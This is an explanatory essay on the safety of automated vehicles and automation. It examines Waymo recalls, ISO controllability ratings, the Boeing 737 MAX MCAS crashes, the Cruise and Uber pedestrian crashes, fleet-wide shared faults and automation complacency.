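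Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes after the remedy, with eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In one incident, on 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). A DMV spokesman said in KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the 18 May incidents.

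Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country and, on 19 November, filed another recall for 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and was keeping its cars off freeways while it developed a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Roadworks are a known condition, and the ISO vocabulary for operational design domains includes temporary structures. But a map made at release cannot include the position of a particular set of cones, which may change overnight. In Phoenix, however, the road authorities had planned the closures in advance, so the information existed before the cars arrived, and in the Bay Area the cones were directly in front of the cars.

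The sequence also bears on how far a fix generalises, which is central to Koopman's example of the two cities. If Waymo's April measures had kept the cars out of closed roads in general, the May incidents should have been rare. Each repair seems to have covered only some closed lanes, though it is unclear from the public reports whether the autumn incidents had the same causes as those in May.

### Flooded roads

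The flooded dip on the hospital route was dangerous because the shuttle might mistake it for an ordinary wet road. When a Waymo car met a real flood, its world model, in the terms of McDermid and colleagues, was good enough, but its decision was wrong. On 20 April 2026, the empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. The company describes the defect as a tendency, on faster roads, to slow but not stop for such water.

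Waymo changed the operating conditions the same day. It used weather-related controls and new maps to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely, and it later recalled 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA acknowledged these restrictions as an interim remedy and asked Waymo to describe the final one.

Narrowing the operational design domain took hours, whereas changing the driving software would have required development and validation. But the restriction works only as well as the company can predict floods. Controls based on rain forecasts and maps of low-lying roads would not keep a car away from a burst water main on a dry afternoon. If the car still slows for water without stopping, it could drive in.

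### When police change the rules

On 6 November 2026, a Waymo car on Highway 280 in San Francisco came up behind police vehicles conducting a traffic break. In a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to keep anyone from passing, usually so that crews can clear something from the road ahead. The Waymo car tried to pass and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

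In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes being confused by a first traffic break after moving to California, but still slowing down and staying behind the patrol car. Hogan argues that driving is social behaviour as much as a set of rules, and that common sense covers situations that have no rule. Engineers are more likely to leave a traffic break off their list of conditions than a school bus, but any Californian police officer could have told them about it, just as anyone who worked at the hospital could have told the shuttle's engineers about the porter.

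Waymo also filed a recall on 19 November over intersections where a person directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer. The designers had plainly planned for officers directing traffic, since the car obeyed at first, but they had not specified what it should do when it lost sight of the officer. A human driver would usually assume that the officer was still there. Waymo had completed an update for this on 6 November.

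### Were these conditions unforeseen?

The table gives an interpretation of each case. The second column gives a judgment on whether engineers could have been expected to list the condition, which the reports don't always state directly.

| Case | Condition | What went wrong | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Known | The car cleared the way when it should have waited | The software |
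| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Known | A remote agent gave a wrong answer | Nothing reported |
| Phoenix ramps | Known type, new place | The cars did not recognise closure signs | The road layout |
| Bay Area lanes, May 2026 | Known type, new place | The cars drove between the cones | The road layout |
| Flood | Known and detected | The car slowed but did not stop | The weather |
| Traffic break | Possibly unlisted | The car tried to pass the police | The rules, for a few minutes |
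| Hidden officer | Known, but the response was incomplete | The car stopped following the officer's directions | The car's view of the officer |

Most of these failures therefore came from faults in specification, perception or repair rather than from an unpredictable world. For example, an update introduced the school-bus fault on streets where school buses were already running.

Unpredictability still matters, because an open context can also produce surprises by combining familiar things. The school-bus fault appeared only when a bus, a rule about priority vehicles and a changed prediction method came together. Engineers had presumably tested each of these, but a complete test of their interactions would involve too many combinations, as with the shuttle's 12 attributes.

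Recalls are also a biased sample. A company is more likely to notice a fault and trace its cause when the fault keeps recurring, and faults caused by common conditions recur more often than those caused by strange ones. A failure in a unique situation may leave a single line in an incident log and never lead to a recall. These reports show that known conditions still cause trouble after 100 million miles, but they can't be used to determine what share of all failures comes from conditions that nobody had listed.

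### How an operating domain changes

Engineers can often learn of roadworks in advance from a road authority, and of bad weather from a forecast. New kinds of vehicle, such as electric scooters, appear with less warning and may stay permanently, though none of these recalls involved one.

An operator changes the conditions its vehicles face when it expands service. Before the pause, Waymo's cars drove on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The construction-zone incidents followed from that expansion, since a car confined to city streets can't enter a closed freeway lane. Waymo opens new areas in stages, with closed-course trials and phased tests on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). This testing can miss a local custom, such as the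 traffic break, if it doesn't happen during the trials.

A larger fleet in the same places also encounters rare events more often. NHTSA's 2025 figures are an estimated 2,000 cars and two million miles a week, or about 1,000 miles per car. A fleet of that size would encounter an event that occurs once in 100 million miles about once a year. Claims Journal mentions reports that Waymo plans a fleet of 20,000. At the same mileage per car, that fleet would encounter such an event about every five weeks. The risk per mile would be the same, but the public would hear of ten times as many incidents, and engineers would have ten times as many chances to learn from them.

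### How people adapt to the machines

People also change their behaviour around automated vehicles, and they may copy habits that are safe only for a machine. In *Driving next to automated vehicle platoons*, Gouy and colleagues (2014) tested this in a simulator by having participants drive alongside platoons, which are groups of automated vehicles travelling close together. The platoon vehicles kept 0.3 seconds apart in one condition and 1.4 seconds apart in the other, which is about 8 and 39 metres at 100 km/h.

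When driving next to the tightly spaced platoons, participants followed the vehicle in front more closely and spent more time less than one second behind it, the researchers' limit for safe following. Automated vehicles can keep such short gaps safely if they brake together, but human drivers need time to see brake lights and react. The platoon could therefore raise the risk of a crash between two ordinary cars, even if it isn't involved in the crash itself. Because the study used a simulator, where crashes have no physical consequences, it can't establish how large the effect would be on a real motorway or whether it would last.

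For *Ghost Driver* (2016), a field study at Stanford University, Rothenbücher and colleagues hid a driver inside a costume made to look like a car seat, so that the car appeared driverless. They observed 67 people who encountered it at a pedestrian crossing and a traffic circle. People generally dealt with the car smoothly, except when it moved into the crossing just as they were about to step out.

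That result is reassuring about first encounters, but it doesn't cover people who have learned from experience that a vehicle like the hospital shuttle always stops. To measure the effect of that experience, observers would have to count how many pedestrians step out at the same crossing soon after the service starts and again several months later.

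## What new risk arises when the system takes a decision a person used to take?

If the council takes the attendant off the hospital shuttle, the street, the software and the pedestrians stay the same, but the shuttle's weaknesses become more dangerous because nobody on board can brake when it fails to. Engineers can estimate the added risk only for tasks they know the attendant performed, and a good attendant also does many things that nobody wrote down.

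### How the requirements tighten

Under ISO 26262, the standard for faults, engineers rate each hazard on three scales. *STEAM & MoSAFE* gives them as severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). S3 means life-threatening or fatal injury, and E4 means a situation that comes up on almost every drive. Controllability is the likelihood that a person involved can still prevent the harm. Together the ratings determine the safety integrity level that the developers must meet. For a hazard rated S3 and E4, the level depends entirely on controllability:

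| Controllability | Who could prevent the harm | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | At least 99% of drivers | B |
| C2 | At least 90% of drivers | C |
| C3 | Fewer than 90% of drivers, or nobody | D |

Suppose a fault in the shuttle's brake controller occasionally delays braking, and nearly every attendant would press the stop button in time. The hazard is C1, so the controller needs level B. Without an attendant, the hazard becomes C3 and the controller needs level D. The parts and the fault are the same, but the developers now have to use the standard's most rigorous design and testing methods.

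Removing the driver doesn't always raise a hazard's rating on this scale, because C3 covers both a hazard that one driver in five fails to control and a hazard with no driver to control it. Loss of braking on all four wheels, for example, is already at level D in an ordinary car. It stays at level D without a driver, even though some drivers would have steered into a hedge or pulled the handbrake to stop the car.

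Controllability also doesn't fall to zero when there is no driver. The ISO definition counts passengers and people near the vehicle, so a pedestrian who jumps back contributes to it. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* proposes counting the system itself as well, since emergency braking can prevent harm until the moment of impact. This is reasonable if the emergency brake isn't affected by the original mistake, but it shouldn't be counted if it relies on the classifier that mistook the woman and her laundry trolley for a parked cart.

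ISO 21448, which covers vehicles that work as built, has no integrity levels. In the initial evaluation, engineers only decide, yes or no, whether an event could cause harm and whether people could generally control it. *On Quantification* calls this a regression from ISO 26262. For engineers who want a numerical target, however, an annex contains the calculation that shortened the shuttle's test distance earlier. Written out, it is:

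*tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour = accepted rate of harm ÷ (P(exposure) × P(no control) × P(severe outcome))*

P(exposure) is the probability that the behaviour happens where it could hurt someone. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, engineers derive the accepted rate of harm from a benchmark, which could be the harm that human drivers cause. With invented figures for the shuttle, the relation gives:

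| | With the attendant | Without the attendant |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted rate of severe injury | Once in 100 million km | Once in 100 million km |
| P(exposure) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| P(no control) | 0.1 | 1 |
| P(severe outcome) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour | Once in 20,000 km | Once in 200,000 km |
| Failure-free test distance for 95% confidence | 60,000 km | 600,000 km |

The requirement becomes ten times stricter, and even this may be too lenient, because an attendant who brakes too late to avoid a collision still makes it less severe. If P(severe outcome) rises from 0.2 to 0.4 when the attendant leaves, the shuttle is allowed to behave hazardously only once in 400,000 km. *On Quantification* makes a related objection, that the annex's probabilities leave out some of the conditions they depend on.

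Another limitation, according to the paper, is that the relation deals with one hazardous behaviour at a time, while several can lead to the same harm. In its example, an automated car behind a lorry with sheets of ice on its roof might follow too closely or swerve badly when the ice falls, and either mistake could injure the car's passengers. The two behaviours therefore have to share one accepted rate of harm. If the shuttle takes over four more of the attendant's decisions, and each could cause the same injury, dividing the accepted rate equally allows one hazardous mistake in 2 million km for each of the five decisions. That is a hundred times stricter than the requirement with the attendant on board.

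### What the person did that nobody specified

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) separates three roles that a person can have in a weapon system. The essential operator makes the weapon work, the moral agent judges whether its use is right, and the fail-safe steps in when something goes wrong. If the shuttle attendant's job description says only "press the stop button if the shuttle fails to brake", it describes the fail-safe role, which is only part of the job.

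One officer performed all three within a few seconds on 17 April 1999, during the Kosovo war. Two American F-15E aircraft had orders to attack a radar in Serbia, and the officer was steering a guided weapon using the picture from its infrared sensor. About twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple, so the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and nothing that anyone could identify as a radar. Engineers could have automated the steering, and a satellite-guided bomb might have flown more accurately, but it would have hit the church.

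On the shuttle, the attendant's unrecorded work is more ordinary. It might include the following:

- **Noticing oddities.** The attendant smells burning, hears a new rattle or sees that a passenger has stopped responding. Burton and colleagues note that a driver can switch off a faulty system, so its components need to be more reliable once nobody can.
- **Reading intentions.** A father on one pavement waves to his daughter on the other, and the attendant expects her to run across.
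- **Breaking a rule to avoid harm.** With an ambulance behind the shuttle at a red light, the attendant edges it over the stop line to let the ambulance through.
- **Recognising that an accident has happened.** The attendant feels a bump, hears someone shout, and gets out to look.

Designers can write some of this into the specification, but a written exception needs limits that a person would apply without thinking. The Waymo cars that drove past school buses to clear the way were applying a rule much like the one the attendant followed at the red light, but an attentive person would have waited behind the buses.

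ISO 21448 doesn't ensure that anyone finds functions missing from the specification. *On Quantification* observes that the standard treats the intended functionality as the specified functionality, so it ignores the semantic gap between them. If a driverless shuttle's specification doesn't mention checking on an unconscious passenger, the shuttle can fully meet the specification while carrying that passenger back and forth for hours.

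People don't perform these functions reliably either. A driver who can cross a stop line for an ambulance can also cross it out of impatience, and some attendants would be looking at their phones when the girl ran out. To carefully estimate the risk of removing people, we would need to know how often they help. Usually nobody records this, because there is no accident to report.

### The pilots Boeing counted on

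In two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, software took over a small decision, and the safety assessment relied on people to correct its mistakes. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that the aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up further when it was already high. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that brought the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

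MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, passed a threshold on even one sensor. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

Boeing's engineers had considered the hazard of MCAS unnecessarily moving the stabiliser as far as it could, and classified it as "major", two categories below "catastrophic". *On Quantification* gives the aviation target for catastrophic failures as less than one in a billion flight hours.

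The classification relied on Boeing's assumption that pilots would easily recognise the movement and could counter it with normal use of the controls, without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing also assumed that they would immediately adjust the trim to relieve the force on the control column, and would follow a memorised procedure. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator.

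Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would have moved it, but did not simulate a fault that would cause the movement. In the real accidents, the cause was a false reading from an angle-of-attack sensor, which also set off other warnings. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and messages warned that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. The airline pilots therefore faced several problems at once, with no indication of which came first, instead of the single clear problem given to the test pilots.

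| Flight | Error in the left sensor | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | About 20° | Cut power to the electric trim, restored it, saw the problem return, cut it again and trimmed by hand | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes, the last few only partly | All 189 people died |
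| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° | Countered two movements, the first only partly, and cut the electric trim, but the data suggest that it was back on shortly before the crash | All 157 people died |

The three crews all reacted differently, and the NTSB found that none of their reactions matched the assumptions. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described a gap between those assumptions and the experience of crews who faced several alarms at once. In terms of the ISO relation, Boeing had used too low a value for P(no control). Three flights are too few to establish the true value, but two crashes in three flights are hard to reconcile with the assumption that pilots could control the hazard with ordinary skill.

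The optimism about pilots also affected the equipment, because a hazard's classification determines how strict the design requirements are. In its later review, the FAA (2021) listed the use of a single angle-of-attack sensor and the repeated MCAS commands as safety issues. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Boeing 737 MAX Report* criticises Boeing for leaving pilots uninformed about MCAS and removing references to it. A safety assessment that depends on a person's reaction is weak if that person doesn't know what the machine might do.

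Better instructions did not prevent the second crash. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued a directive that described the symptoms and told crews to cut the electric trim and leave it off. The Ethiopian crew did cut it. The procedure was correct on paper but very hard to carry out in their situation, because the nose was already out of trim and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The power appears to have been back on about half a minute before impact.

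### The car that pulled over

On the 737 MAX, a person still had the last chance to prevent harm. The robotaxi that hit a pedestrian in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023 had no one on board. It belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, whose filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024) includes a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise had hired. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) assembles a timeline from that analysis and the accompanying report by Cruise's lawyers.

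The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both moved towards the crosswalk on the far side of the junction. The times below count from the moment the robotaxi hit the woman.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The woman steps into the crosswalk against the pedestrian signal. The robotaxi soon predicts that she will clear its lane, and keeps accelerating |
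| −4.7 s | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking first |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of it |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi sends commands to brake and steer away |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 s | It comes to a stop with her underneath |
| +1.83 s | It sets off again to pull over |
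| +8.8 s | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph |

Accounts differ on whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman, citing a later page of the same analysis, argues that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented contact. The robotaxi was travelling at 18.4 mph, or 8.2 metres a second, so stopping within 6.6 metres would have required steady braking of 5.2 m/s². A delay of 0.2 seconds would have raised that to 6.9 m/s², which is hard braking but possible on a dry road. Most people need about 1.5 seconds to react even to an obvious hazard, so a driver who began to react only when she landed would have braked too late.

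But a person might have reacted earlier. The robotaxi's software predicted that the paths of the Nissan and the woman might cross, but it did not account for how a collision between them would affect the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi held its speed for about a second after the Nissan struck her. Koopman argues that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved when they saw a pedestrian trapped in the next lane. He also notes that the robotaxi sped up by 8 mph while she was crossing directly in front of it, although California law requires drivers to take care and slow down for people in a crosswalk.

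The decision to pull over is easier to judge. The software chose its response to a collision based partly on what the car had hit and where. It treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a person, so it didn't need to recognise the woman, but it did need to locate her. Just before impact, the lidar could detect only one of her legs, raised towards the next lane, and the software classified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact and to make an emergency stop after a frontal one. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a mislabelled lane edge in its map led the software to reject that position.

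Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault that could have contributed, so this hazard is the kind ISO 21448 covers. The designers wanted the car to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state for a system that can't continue. That was sensible, since a car that blocks a lane after a minor scrape can cause another crash. But a woman was under this car, and the safest thing for her was for it to stay where it had stopped. Koopman points out that a minimal risk condition need not carry the least possible risk.

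According to Exponent, an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Human drivers needed no specific rule for this beyond the general duty to stop after an accident. The robotaxi had some of the same evidence, since a side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but its software never identified or tracked them. The car stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

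The comparison with people has limits, because a person at the wheel can recognise an accident and still leave. In the same crash, the Nissan's driver hit the woman without braking, then fled.

Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact. By then it was already pulling over, and their video was slightly delayed. Remote assistants have almost no control over a car that waits only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Koopman recommends a brief wait for human advice after any collision. This would block a lane, and he suggests that public criticism of earlier robotaxis stranded in traffic may have pushed the designers towards having the car move quickly.

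This was the first time in more than five million miles that a Cruise robotaxi had injured a pedestrian. That record was evidence of how often the cars hit people, but however good it was, it had not tested what they would decide to do after hitting someone.

### One rule in every vehicle

If the Nissan's driver has a habit of not looking ahead, the habit endangers people around one car, but a faulty rule in a robotaxi's software is present in every robotaxi that runs the same version. Scharre makes this argument about autonomous weapons. People in the same situation tend to make different mistakes, and thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to all make the same one, whereas identical machines can because they lack that variety.

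According to Scharre, the possible damage depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the machine can continue before someone corrects it. A homing missile that flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar chosen by a person can do limited harm if its targeting software fails. A weapon that circles for over two and a half hours in search of radars has more chances to find a wrong target. Scharre then adds up the possible damage from all weapons of the same type in use at once. He also describes two cases in which American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft even though people had to approve the firing. The operators failed to prevent either mistake, but they could stop the system before it fired at more friendly aircraft.

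Human drivers and autonomous vehicles can have the same average number of failures but differ in how many fail at once. Suppose a city has 1,000 taxi drivers, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake on any day, independently of the others. On average there is one mistake a day, and a day with ten or more would occur about once in nine million days. Now suppose that 1,000 robotaxis share a program, and that on one day in 1,000 a condition arises that makes it fail in all of them. The average is still one failure a day, but about every three years all 1,000 fail on the same day, causing more crashes than the city's ambulances could handle.

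How many vehicles fail together depends on the triggering condition. A classifier that misreads laundry trolleys causes separate accidents over months, because a trolley appears on only one crossing at a time. A snowstorm, a network outage or a change of date can affect the whole fleet in the same hour. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighter jets whose computers all shut down as they crossed the international date line, because of a software problem that testing had missed. Koopman mentions mass strandings of robotaxis, which he thinks a backup driver in each car would probably have eased or prevented.

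The risk from a shared fault grows the longer it goes uncorrected. After the crash in San Francisco, Cruise kept its cars on the road, and its chief executive called the crash an extremely rare event. California suspended the company's driverless permits 22 days after the crash, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November. In the meantime, the rest of the fleet presumably had the same instructions for a side impact. Unlike a crash caused by a human driver, a robotaxi crash is evidence about the rest of the fleet.

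The same uniformity makes faults quicker to fix. Waymo installed its first school-bus correction across the fleet in less than two weeks, and nobody could retrain thousands of human drivers that quickly. But an update had also introduced the fault. An operator can reduce this risk by trying new software on a few cars first, though rare faults may take a long time to appear. If Waymo had tried the August software on 5% of its fleet, the first school-bus citation would have taken about 15 weeks to occur, on average.

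Human mistakes aren't fully independent either. Many drivers make the same mistake at a badly designed junction, and black ice can cause crashes across a city on the same morning. Scharre's argument is also stronger for weapons, which seek out targets, than for cars, where a fault usually hurts someone only in an unlucky situation. It still gives regulators a reason to look beyond the average crash rate, since two fleets with the same average can have very different numbers of crashes on their worst days.

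### Risks removed, moved and added

Handing decisions to software also removes dangers of human driving. Software doesn't get tired or drunk, and it doesn't speed up out of anger. The full benefit comes only when nobody on board has to take over. At Level 3, a drunk or sleepy person may still be the fallback, and people tend to pay less attention when a machine handles most of a task. Human drivers in nearby cars can also still be tired or drunk.

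Many other risks move to a different person or time. The table combines the cases above with ordinary features of driving. It doesn't weigh the entries against each other, which would take crash data.

| Change | Risk | What happens when the machine takes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Fatigue | No driver can fall asleep at the wheel |
| Removed | Intoxication | No driver can be drunk or drugged |
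| Removed | Distraction and anger | No driver looks at a phone or races another car |
| Moved | Misjudging a scene | The mistake passes from the driver to the software and the people who train and test it |
| Moved | Choosing between conflicting rules | Engineers make the choice months in advance, without seeing the street |
| Moved | A hasty or tired decision | A remote assistant can make it for a car in another state |
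| Moved | Missing a worn tyre or a strange noise | Depot staff and sensors have to notice it |
| Added | A shared fault | One faulty rule can act in every vehicle with the same software |
| Added | Mistakes an alert person would rarely make | A car drives on with someone underneath it |
| Added | Reliance on an assumed rescuer | The design depends on a reaction that people may not manage, as on the 737 MAX |
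| Added | An attack on many vehicles | An intruder who finds one weakness may be able to use it across a fleet |

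## What happens to the people who supervise, take over or receive advice?

Designers who hand a decision to a machine usually keep a person involved. The hospital shuttle may have an attendant on board or an assistant at a screen in another city, and a doctor may read a program's recommendation before treating a patient. Safety then depends partly on how well these people do a job that the machine has changed.

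### The cases left over

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem with examples from process plants and flight decks. It argues that designers who regard human operators as unreliable, and want to eliminate them, automate every task they know how to automate. The operators are left with the remaining tasks, which are mostly watching the machine and taking over or calling for help when it goes wrong.

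Taking over requires skills that the operators no longer practise. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots in one direction and then the other. These skills fade without use, so a veteran who has only watched the controls for years may perform like a beginner. Operators usually have to take over because something unusual has happened, and that requires more skill than normal running does. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have.

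Operators who take over suddenly also know too little about the current situation. People who ran a plant by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act within seconds has no time for this.

Watching an automated system is no easier. Laboratory studies going back to 1950 found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The automation may also compensate for a growing fault, which hides the fault until nobody can control it.

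Bainbridge still recommended automatic shutdown for processes that are simple and cheap to shut down. A process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process. For slower failures, operators can practise by controlling the process by hand for part of each shift, or in a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody knows about, so the training has to teach general strategies. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, since they get the least practice at work.

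These effects vary with the task. A shuttle attendant who only has to press a stop button has little skill to lose, while a pilot flying an aircraft with its nose out of trim needs a great deal of skill, but either can stop paying attention.

### What experiments found

Researchers compare systems by their degree of automation. In an example from *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, an alarm that identifies a specific problem is more automated than a general warning light, and a system that also recommends a response is more automated still.

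*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and Wickens, 2013) combined 18 experiments to find out how the degree of automation affects the people who use it. With more automation, people and machine together performed better and the people had less work, as long as the automation worked. When it failed, people who had relied on more automation coped worse and had poorer situation awareness (their grasp of what was going on). These losses were most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions, taking over part of the decision.

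One of the studies they cite, by Endsley and Kiris (1995), suggests how this happens. Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, which then failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and participants lost less awareness when they had kept more control. The most likely explanation for the loss was that participants had gone from working out answers to passively receiving them.

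Automation can also help people in a crisis. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which people controlled a single process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a more complex cockpit simulator. In another experiment, pilots planned further ahead during an aircraft emergency when the autopilot was on, perhaps because it left them free to think. The autopilot was still working in both cases, so these results don't contradict the finding about failures.

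Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex real work. They think complex systems behave in ways nobody can deduce from simpler ones, and would instead build knowledge by observing the work itself. Their objection weakens any numerical forecast for a ship's control centre, for example, but applies less to supervising a car, which is closer to the simple monitoring tasks in the laboratory.

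Even for cars, earlier findings are mixed, as Vasta and Biondi (2025) report in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, a meta-analysis of supervised driving. Some studies found that drivers glanced away from the road markedly more often when the system was on. Some found that partial automation led to unsuitable levels of mental workload, while others found about the same level as in manual driving. Not all supervisors become inattentive, so a safety case that relies on them needs data on the particular system and its users.

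### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. One employee sat behind the wheel to supervise the car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's records. The times below are measured from the impact.

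| Time | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| −6 s | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| −5.6 s | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| −5.2 to −2.7 s | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| −2.6 s | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| −1.5 s | Returns to "other" and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
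| −1.2 s | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, and begins to suppress braking | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| −0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Watching the road |
| −0.02 s | Disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

Uber's software predicted movement partly by assigning each type of object a likely goal, such as following its lane. It did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could still have predicted the woman's path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never did. Each time the classification changed, the software also discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, usually a stationary one. The sensors had tracked her for more than four seconds before the software predicted a collision.

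Uber knew that people crossed the road away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators had occasionally encountered such pedestrians, and their training covered them. Under ISO 21448, the scenario belonged in area 2 (known and hazardous), and Uber left it to the operator in the car to respond.

Another design choice made the operator more important. To prevent false alarms from making the car brake violently, Uber programmed the software to suppress braking for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard. The software did not alert the operator when that second began. Afterwards it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. If the car had braked at Uber's limit of 7 m/s² as soon as the software detected the emergency, it would have hit the woman at roughly 17 mph instead of 39. This estimate ignores the time that brakes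 need to build up force.

Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its system on and its sensors working ideally. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down. On the previous lap, she had looked away for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. A camera recorded her, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed such videos. About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

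An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, about 74 metres from the woman, and the NTSB estimates that the operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. At the car's speed, full braking would have stopped it in about 22 metres, so the operator would have had to brake within about 2.6 seconds of leaving the curve to stop in time.

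On the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If she had responded three seconds after the end of the curve, she would have been slightly too late to stop, but the impact speed would have fallen to about 27 mph. If the system had alerted her at the first detection, 5.6 seconds before impact, the same response time would have left her 50 metres to brake. But at that point the software had detected only an object outside the car's path, which it misclassified as a vehicle, and if it had sounded an alert for every such object, she would soon have learned to ignore alerts.

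The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which is inadequate monitoring of a machine that seldom fails, but one crash can't establish that. She was breaking a company rule and had placed the phone within view before setting off, and prosecutors later charged her. But she had also completed the route 73 times with the system driving, which may have persuaded her that looking away was safe. Research cited by the NTSB found that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that fail less often, so improvements to Uber's software could have made its operators less watchful.

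### Handing back control at the edge

A machine that hands over the situations it can't handle leaves people with the hardest ones. In an invented example, a driver meets 10,000 ordinary situations and 100 difficult ones. Driving by hand, the driver makes a serious mistake in one of every 10,000 ordinary situations and one of every 50 difficult ones. A driver who has to take over suddenly, out of practice and without having followed the traffic, makes a serious mistake in one of every 10 difficult situations. The table is for a machine assumed to make no mistakes in the situations it keeps.

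| Who drives | Mistakes in ordinary situations | Mistakes in difficult situations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, throughout | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The machine, handing over all 100 difficult situations | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| The machine, handing over 10 of the difficult situations | 0 | 1 | 1 |

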